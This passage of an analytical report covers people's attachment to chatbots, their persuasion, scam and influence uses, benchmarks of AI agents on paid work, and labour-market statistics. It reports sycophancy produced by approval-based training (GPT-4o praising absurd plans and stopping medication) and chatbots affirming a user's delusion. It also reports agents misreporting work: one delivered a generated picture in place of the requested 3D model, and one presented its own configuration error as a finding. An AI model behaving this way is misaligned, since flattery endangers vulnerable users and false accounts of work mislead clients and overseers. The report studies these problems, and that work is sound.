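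Personal advice is also the area where people trust chatbots least. Enock and Margetts found that 38 per cent of their respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat about relationships, compared with 63 to 71 per cent on subjects such as elections, health and the law. The figure for friends and family on relationships was 90 per cent. If trust is a guide to influence, chatbots may influence the general public more when they provide factual information than when they give personal advice.

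### What the companies' own records show

Companies can examine conversations directly. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9 per cent of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, were "affective". Anthropic defines these as personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, such as counselling, relationship advice or romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations.

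These figures look much lower than those from the surveys, but they count conversations, not people. If every user had 35 conversations a month, 2.9 per cent would be enough for each of them to have one emotional conversation that month. Claude's users may also be unusual, and Anthropic did not examine delusions or extreme use, where the most serious harm would probably occur.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week, such as an exclusive bond with the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this is about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI counted only attachment that looked unhealthy and was visible in what people typed, so a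 much larger number might call ChatGPT a friend.

Outages are a different kind of evidence, because users don't choose when they happen. AISI studied a Reddit forum of about 2.5 million members for users of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the rate rose more than thirtyfold. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, and compared their state to withdrawal.

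The complaints about the outage are good evidence that some users are strongly attached, but a poor guide to how many. People also complain when their email stops working, and even a thousand posts an hour could come from only 0.04 per cent of the forum's members.

### GPT-4o

The best-known case of mass attachment involved GPT-4o, a general assistant rather than a companion app. It became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. OpenAI updated it on 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and people's decisions to stop taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

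OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Together, it said, these changes had weakened the signal that was keeping flattery in check. The new version did well in the company's standard tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

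Training on approval can produce flattery even if no user asks for it and no engineer wants it. In the textbook version, a developer collects people's choices between pairs of replies and fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The scores are chosen so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies without changing too much from how it wrote before. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), where a smaller β means the developer puts more weight on high scores.

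Suppose two replies are equally useful, but one contains a compliment and people prefer it 55 per cent of the time. Its score is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by about e² ≈ 7.4, so a model that flattered people in 10 per cent of such cases before training would do so in about 45 per cent afterwards. With β = 0.05, it would do so in 86 per cent. These values of β are only illustrative, and people using rating buttons judge one reply at a time instead of comparing two, but the same reasoning applies. Training can turn a preference too slight for most users to notice in themselves into the model's normal way of talking.

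This is the easily collected feedback Barnes had in mind, but it rewards a model for pleasing people rather than changing their minds, so a developer who wanted a persuasive model would have to reward something else.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the new model was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Many users hated GPT-5, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner overnight. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

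People protested the removal of GPT-4o for different reasons. Some were attached to it, while others preferred its prose, had built their work around it, or objected to losing a product without notice. Nobody seems to have measured the proportions, so the protest doesn't prove that the model had emotional power over its users. Still, a company with several hundred million users reversed a decision because customers wanted a particular model back, and nobody had designed the model to make them campaign for it.

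OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people on the free version couldn't choose it. Even if ChatGPT had only 400 million daily users, 0.1 per cent of them would be 400,000 people.

Companies partly control how strongly their chatbots invite attachment. OpenAI asked clinicians to compare GPT-4o with an October 2025 version of GPT-5 in difficult conversations with users who seemed emotionally reliant. The newer model gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers. When a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people, OpenAI now trains the model to reply warmly but point them back towards other people.

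Replacing the model had not been enough. On OpenAI's automated tests of emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 50 per cent of cases, and the October version in 97 per cent. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the tests, and it chose hard cases, so these scores don't show how the models behave in ordinary use.

### Delusions and deaths

Some users have suffered much worse than disappointment over a retired model. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

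The case report is valuable because the psychiatrists could read what the chatbot wrote. The report makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but can't show what would have happened without it. People in the early stages of psychosis also find confirmation of their beliefs in television, radio and religious texts. Unlike a television, a chatbot replies to them, and a model trained to please may agree with them.

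Lawsuits provide more detail, though a complaint is one side's account. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide that April at 16, sued OpenAI. They say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from telling his family and discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

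Both accounts of the Raine conversations could be accurate, since a model can recommend a helpline many times and still fail at critical moments. OpenAI has said that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, among other situations, and an attached user is most likely to have long conversations. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* notes that a court has since coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

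None of these cases shows how often such harm happens. OpenAI's estimates come closest to a rate. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculates that these percentages amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

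Rare conditions are hard to count, because even a good detector produces many false alarms. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged each week would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures include false positives and could change significantly as its methods improve.

The figures also include people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. The World Health Organization estimates that about 0.3 per cent of people have schizophrenia, so a service with 800 million users would have many users with psychosis even if it had no effect on their mental health.

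Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year, whatever software they used. It is therefore unsurprising that some people who died had been talking to ChatGPT, and the evidence in a particular case has to come from what the chatbot wrote.

But the large background number could also hide a real effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 1 per cent, they would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, and the increase would not show up in national statistics. They could equally be preventing that many deaths by talking to people who have nobody else to talk to in the middle of the night. To find out, researchers would need records that link chatbot use to health over time, with a credible comparison group. Neither OpenAI's percentages nor the lawsuits include such a group.

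### Fraud and political influence

Fraudsters deliberately use AI for emotional persuasion. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped people run romance scams. The bot offered Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence, for writing messages that would win a victim's trust. This service closely resembles the "coach" that Kokotajlo imagined five years earlier.

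The popularity of such a tool shows that scammers find it useful, but not how much more money they make with it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) provides one of the few measurements. In a small experiment, participants chatted for a week with what they believed was another person. They trusted the AI more than the human operators, and 46 per cent complied with the AI's request at the end, compared with 18 per cent for the humans.

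That result comes closer than most of the trials to the missing experiment on attachment, because the AI spent days building a relationship before it asked for anything. But the sample was small, and the request was harmless, far less serious than asking for someone's savings. The experiment also can't separate the effect of trust from the AI's other advantages, such as answering promptly and staying attentive.

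AI also helps potential victims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. This ratio doesn't show which side benefits more, because asking about a suspicious text message takes seconds, while one successful scam can go on for months.

Reports on political campaigns are less dramatic. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks of various kinds. It has also found that most of the influence campaigns it caught reached few real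 people.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, with little visible effect.

Companies can only report the campaigns they catch on their own systems, and competent operators might avoid detection or run an open model on their own computers. Views and shares are also a crude measure of influence. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) came closer to measuring persuasion by studying DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia that began using AI to rewrite articles in September 2023. The site then published far more articles, and in a survey experiment the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

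AI thus made DCWeekly's propaganda cheaper but not noticeably better, and the site still had to find readers. Reaching people was also a large part of the problem in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Romance scammers face less of this problem once a victim answers, because the victim keeps coming back to talk.

### Attachment before skill

Large numbers of people formed ties to AI before it could do much paid work unaided. Some people grieved when GPT-4o disappeared, though the evaluator METR had put its time horizon, the length of software task it could complete half the time, at roughly ten minutes. XiaoIce had won its huge following even earlier, when language models were far weaker.

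Companionship is easier partly because mistakes matter less. A chatbot that forgets the name of a user's sister can apologise and carry on, while one that puts the wrong figure in a tax return has failed at the job. The user is also the only judge of a companion, and usually wants it to succeed. Frey and Osborne's social bottleneck was based on the assumption that people would form a relationship with a machine only if it understood them well, but many users turned out to be less demanding.

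Early attachment is therefore weaker evidence of persuasive skill than it seems. It shows that people were willing to bond with mediocre software, not that the software could change the mind of someone who resisted. AI companions also trail AI at work on at least one measure. In Pew's survey, 38 per cent of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work, more than nine times the share of adults who used them for companionship.

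Attachment has also spread partly through products that people adopted for other reasons. Among companion users in the Elon survey, 83 per cent used ChatGPT and only 8 per cent used Character.AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet may end up talking to it about their marriage. As general assistants get better at work, more people will have a reason to keep one open all day, so progress in automation could expose more people to emotional persuasion.

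## Tests of AI on paid work

It is easier to test whether AI can do a job than whether it can win someone's trust, because a researcher can pay a professional to do the same task and compare the results. There are three main kinds of test. Some researchers give an AI real freelance projects and ask whether a client would accept the work. Others estimate an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts. One employer has given AI models the work its staff do and graded them by the same standard.

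Results vary widely between tests. In early 2026, one model did about as well as professionals on a set of office tasks but failed more than 97 per cent of a set of freelance projects.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, nearly all of which people had already done for money. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers copies of old work. The projects include product animation, architecture, data analysis and game development. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

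An AI agent, a model that can run programs and operate a computer through many steps without help, receives the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects. Stronger models were released that autumn, so the best rate is probably higher now, but no scores for them seem to have been published.

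In one of the projects, a client wants to see their engagement ring with a marquise stone, a narrow oval with pointed ends, instead of its rectangular emerald-cut stone. The agent gets a photograph and a table of specifications, and has to build the ring as a 3D model, redesign the setting to hold the new stone, and make photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone had a simple rounded design that the Center for AI Safety considered low-effort and unprofessional. Jewellers often put V-shaped prongs over the tips of a marquise stone because the tips chip easily, so the person making the ring would notice the difference even if someone glancing at the picture might not.

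Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered that instead.

To catch the fake, someone has to open the 3D file and look at it. Agents are bad at this because operating professional software through a screen and mouse is still one of their weakest skills. They also tend to overrate their own work, so the Center for AI Safety now adds a second agent that criticises each draft until it approves one or the budget runs out. This helps, but AI critics are also too lenient. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3 and 8.3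 per cent.

An agent that can't tell when its work is bad is expensive to use, because the client pays for the failures too. The freelancers' fees for all 240 projects came to about $144,000, or $600 each. Suppose an agency tried Fable 5 on everything and hired a freelancer whenever it failed. At the test's spending limit of $150 per project, the sums would be:

Cost of the AI: 240 × $150 = $36,000

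Freelancers' fees avoided: 38 × $600 = $22,800

The agency would lose money even if checking the work cost nothing. Fable 5 usually finishes below the limit, though, and the agency would break even at an average of $95 per project. If it knew in advance which 38 projects would succeed, it would spend at most $5,700 on AI and save about $17,000, or 12 per cent of the total. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings called "autoflation" that is calculated the same way. When the AI fails, autoflation counts the freelancer's fee but not the cost of the failed attempt.

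Some of the sixfold rise in the automation rate came from better test conditions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, points out that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent after an early round of these improvements, so better models probably account for most of the rise.

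Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the rate can't keep multiplying by six. If the odds of success kept growing as they did over those nine months, from about 1:39 to about 1:5, the automation rate would be nearly 60 per cent by April 2027. It could easily be much lower, because every agent so far has failed on the remaining projects.

The evaluators in the original study agreed with each other more than 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable. When only 2.5 per cent of projects pass, two evaluators who each passed that share at random would agree on about 95 per cent of projects (0.975² + 0.025²). Agreement on the newer models' projects would be better evidence, because more of them pass.

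### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons are probably the most widely quoted measure of progress towards automated work. The organisation pays skilled people to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's time horizon is *h* hours, the curve puts the model's chance of success at

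1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours. If the trend held, reaching it would take

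log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, and 2.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 9.5 months,

which means around September 2027. Progress used to be slower. From 2019 to 2025, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. At seven months per doubling, the one-month horizon would arrive in about June 2028.

The current horizon is also uncertain, because few of METR's older tasks were long enough to challenge the best models. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent pace. So even a large error in the starting point would move the date by only months, and a change in the trend would matter more.

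A model with a one-month horizon would still be far from doing a month of somebody's job, partly because the horizon only requires success half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. Then β is about 0.86, and the curve gives a 99 per cent chance of success only on tasks about 1/200 as long as the horizon, or about 50 minutes for this model. This is only a rough guide, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measuring reliability at 99 per cent would take many more tasks.

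A 50 per cent success rate can still be more useful than it sounds. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed about a third, with mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could safely delegate those, but someone would have to identify them for every model and every kind of task.

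METR also says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, with complete instructions and results that a program can usually score. The people it times are new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. Models do substantially worse when METR scores their work holistically rather than automatically. The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

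The two tests suggest that a time horizon in software is a poor predictor of performance on other work. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index took 11.5 hours. If those projects were like METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 should have completed about half of them, but it completed 4.2 per cent. The models did no worse on longer projects and, if anything, did slightly better. Current agents can't transcribe music, which doesn't take a skilled professional long, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A one-month software horizon in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of when an AI could take on a month-long job in architecture or video.

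### One employer's own standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's own employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

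Epoch graded the results against the same requirements it would apply to a person's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task", because the same work from a person would have been rejected or sent back.

While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A person could make the same mistake, but a colleague would probably ask why so many answers were missing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but designed a chart so cluttered that it was hard to read.

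In November, Epoch tested six recent models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, no better than its predecessor a month earlier. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, much as the automated judge was too lenient on freelance projects.

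An average of 82 per cent is further from full automation than it looks. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one independently with probability 0.82, it would meet all of them only 2 per cent of the time (0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.019). To meet all 20 half the time, it would need a probability of about 0.97 for each. Mistakes tend to cluster, so a model would produce both perfect work and very bad work more often than this suggests. Epoch's employees presumably make mistakes in some first drafts too, but they can fix them when someone points them out.

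Employees also learn from such corrections. A designer who submitted a cluttered chart in her first week would probably make a better one in her second. Epoch AI separately uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they struggled to improve.

The test is small and covers a single research organisation, so it provides little evidence about nursing or accountancy. The choice of tasks also makes it harder for AI than for people, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing the remaining tasks even as it takes over more of the work.

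### What the benchmarks leave out

On OpenAI's GDPval, by contrast, AI already looks ready to do office work. Experts in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks for it, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or writing up an insurance investigation. Other experts then compared the AI's output with a professional's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro's work was at least as good as the professional's on 74 per cent of tasks.

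Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor that covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Test | What the AI receives | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Only the information it needs | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Relevant documents among many irrelevant ones | 2 hours | 30% |
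| Remote Labor Index | Only the information it needs | 29 hours | 4% |

The standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the type of work. GDPval mostly consists of research and writing tasks, and the answers are usually text or office files, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index mostly requires images, video, audio and 3D models, so an agent that wrote excellent reports but couldn't edit a video would do badly on it.

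APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet models did far worse on it than on GDPval. One likely reason is that the agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients, as a new analyst at a bank would. But Mercor's experts used language models to help make the tasks harder, so the low scores may exaggerate how difficult ordinary banking work is for AI.

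Brand and Burnham identify problems that all three tests share. The AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, with no chance to ask what the client meant or to revise a draft. The tasks are also separate from the rest of a business, so the AI never has to remember details such as the finance director's dislike of pie charts or a discount the company stopped offering last spring. They think that even an AI with a perfect score would turn many professionals into people who delegate and check work, rather than replace them. That would be a big change, but well short of broad labour automation.

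People disagree about which jobs such tests should cover. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing tasks by an industry's share of the economy, because AI's effects are uneven and much ordinary work doesn't justify the cost of the best models. Its benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on areas such as chip design, finance and law. This selection makes sense for tracking where AI will matter first, but economic transformation depends mostly on breadth across industries, so a test of transformation needs to include the ordinary ones.

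A high score is also poor evidence of economic effects. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. The eight-week persuasion experiment found a similar difference between tests and ordinary use.

### Famous problems solved before floor plans

A lack of intelligence is unlikely to explain these failures. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and the same systems are strong in neighbouring fields. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, yet it fell short of Epoch's standard for an ordinary employee on every task.

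GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer case. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record of 170 for mathematics on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But it is also the model that mistook a badly chosen setting for a scientific discovery. The hard part of that experiment was noticing a mistake without being asked to look for one. In mathematics, a proof checker catches the model's mistakes, but a mistake in a week-long project can go unnoticed until a client complains.

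AI therefore seems to lag at broad, unsupervised work rather than at reasoning as such. Breadth matters because the automation rate averages over many trades, and one missing skill, such as hearing whether a soundtrack is in time with the pictures, can make AI fail a whole category of projects. Some of the missing skills are improving quickly. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

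The mathematical results also count against the evolutionary argument for expecting superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion. AI out-persuaded champion debaters in experiments published in June 2026, a few months before it settled those famous problems. This comparison slightly understates AI's mathematical ability, because solving a problem that every mathematician has failed to solve is much harder than beating 56 debaters in short text chats. But it suggests that neither ability was ever far ahead of the other.

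In tests, AI achieved superhuman persuasion by text and research-level mathematics before it could do most remote work. In July 2026, the best agent tested still failed about five out of six freelance projects. The gap may be short, though, because the automation rate is rising fast.

### Clients and colleagues

Tests of AI on paid work leave out almost all of the social part of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people, physical work, and work such as search-engine marketing whose results take time to appear. GDPval includes an account manager's quote and a customer service email, but no customer replies to either. In Epoch's test, the models had a Google account but nobody to ask for help.

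For each task in *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the software company Zapier creates a small simulated business with customer records and an inbox, then gives the agent a request that a real employee might get. It scores only the data in the business's systems, so an agent that updates the records correctly gets full marks whatever it writes in its reply.

There are good practical reasons to test AI without real clients, who are expensive and inconsistent and would never have exactly the same conversation with two agents. Even some generous definitions of success exclude work that involves dealing with people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" artificial general intelligence, but on a definition limited to intellectual tasks done with a computer. Mollick acknowledges that this leaves out such work and most actual jobs.

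Nobody has properly tested Frey and Osborne's original claim that the need for social intelligence would slow automation, because the persuasion experiments measure social skill outside of work and the work benchmarks leave it out. Combining the two sets of results wouldn't test the claim either, since persuading a stranger about rail policy is a different skill from getting a vague client to say what she wants, or telling her that the budget won't cover it. No major benchmark seems to measure coordination with colleagues, the part of social skill that Deming emphasised.

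Adding people to the tests could raise or lower the scores. Agents might misread what a client wants, or agree to every request and miss the deadline. But a client could also look at the first draft of the ring and ask for better prongs, and agents that can't judge their own work would benefit most from such feedback. The freelancers may well have had similar comments before they finished the work that AI now has to match.

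An experiment could directly test whether a lack of social skill limits how much paid work AI can automate. Researchers could take a sample of freelance projects, remove a few important details from the briefs and hire people to play the clients. Half of the AI agents would work alone, and half could ask the clients questions and show them drafts. Human freelancers would do the same projects under the same two conditions. If contact with clients helped the freelancers much more than the agents, social skill would be part of what limits automation. If it helped the agents more, current benchmarks would be understating how much paid work AI could do with a patient client.

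## Jobs, adoption and productivity statistics

By late 2026, AI had affected the US economy mainly through companies' spending on building it, and much less through its use. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, combines data on investment, revenue and prices with surveys of AI use and other economists' research on jobs and productivity. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and the prices of memory chips and some other goods have risen enough to push up overall inflation. AI use is growing fast, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on employment look small and mixed so far, and the effects on productivity look small.

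Spending on data centres adds to GDP even if nobody finds a profitable use for them, so a building boom is weak evidence that AI is transforming the economy. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates that software, data centres and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026. But the boom may add less to GDP than headlines suggest, because GDP counts only domestic production, and in some quarters imports of computers and parts offset much of the gain.

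### Many users, little use

Estimates of how many people and firms use AI vary widely. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a survey in which 55 per cent of people in the United States said they used AI in August 2025, and a Stanford University report that 78 per cent of businesses used it in 2024. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to put the share of firms using AI at about 18 per cent at the end of 2025.

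Part of the explanation is that most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. The 18 per cent of firms that use it therefore probably employ much more than 18 per cent of workers. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email also counts as a user in a survey of people, even if their employer doesn't know.

Surveys agree more on how deeply people use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) and *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) both describe workplace adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives Baslandze and colleagues surveyed believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

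Shallow use may be enough to explain why AI is hard to see in national productivity. Suppose half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their work, and it saves them a quarter of the time on that tenth. The total saving is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.25 per cent of working hours.

If this happened over three years, it would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that from year to year.

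### Rising productivity

US productivity has been rising. Output grew by about 2.5 per cent a year over three years while employment growth slowed to near zero, according to Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco figures reported in *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026). Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (February 2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford saw the start of an AI productivity take-off, while Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation.

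Carollo and colleagues side mostly with Slok on productivity, because the pickup largely began before generative AI came into wide use. Soto and colleagues provide another test by comparing sectors. They calculate productivity growth as

Δ ln(real value added) − Δ ln(average weekly hours × employment),

which is the growth in output that more working time doesn't explain. Productivity has grown faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, such as information, finance and professional services, than in less exposed ones such as construction and hospitality. But it was already growing faster there, and the trends have stayed fairly steady. If AI were driving productivity, the difference between the sectors should be widening.

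This comparison rules out causes that affect every sector equally, such as a general recovery in demand, but not causes that mainly affect offices. It would probably miss an effect as small as 0.4 points a year.

### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, regularly checks whether AI is changing the kinds of jobs people have. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The analysis also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

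The reasoning, which the researchers set out in a 2025 article for Brookings, is that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs most at risk. Their main measure is a dissimilarity index,

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ(now) − *p*ᵢ(then)|,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of workers in occupation *i*. If two workers in every hundred moved from clerical work to nursing and nothing else changed, *D* would be 2 per cent.

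Yale's method relies on timing to separate AI from other causes. The 2025 edition found that the mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) notes that the faster change began before AI was common at work. An index for the whole workforce is good at detecting mass displacement, but it can easily miss a large change in a small group and can't detect changes in the work people do under the same job title.

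### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, and divide the ranking into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three:

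0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent.

Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, so a general slump in those occupations is an unlikely cause. The decline came from firms hiring fewer young workers, not from dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

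Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some respect other than exposure. The table covers firms with records going back to 2018. It shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in employment growth |
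|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (could be zero) |

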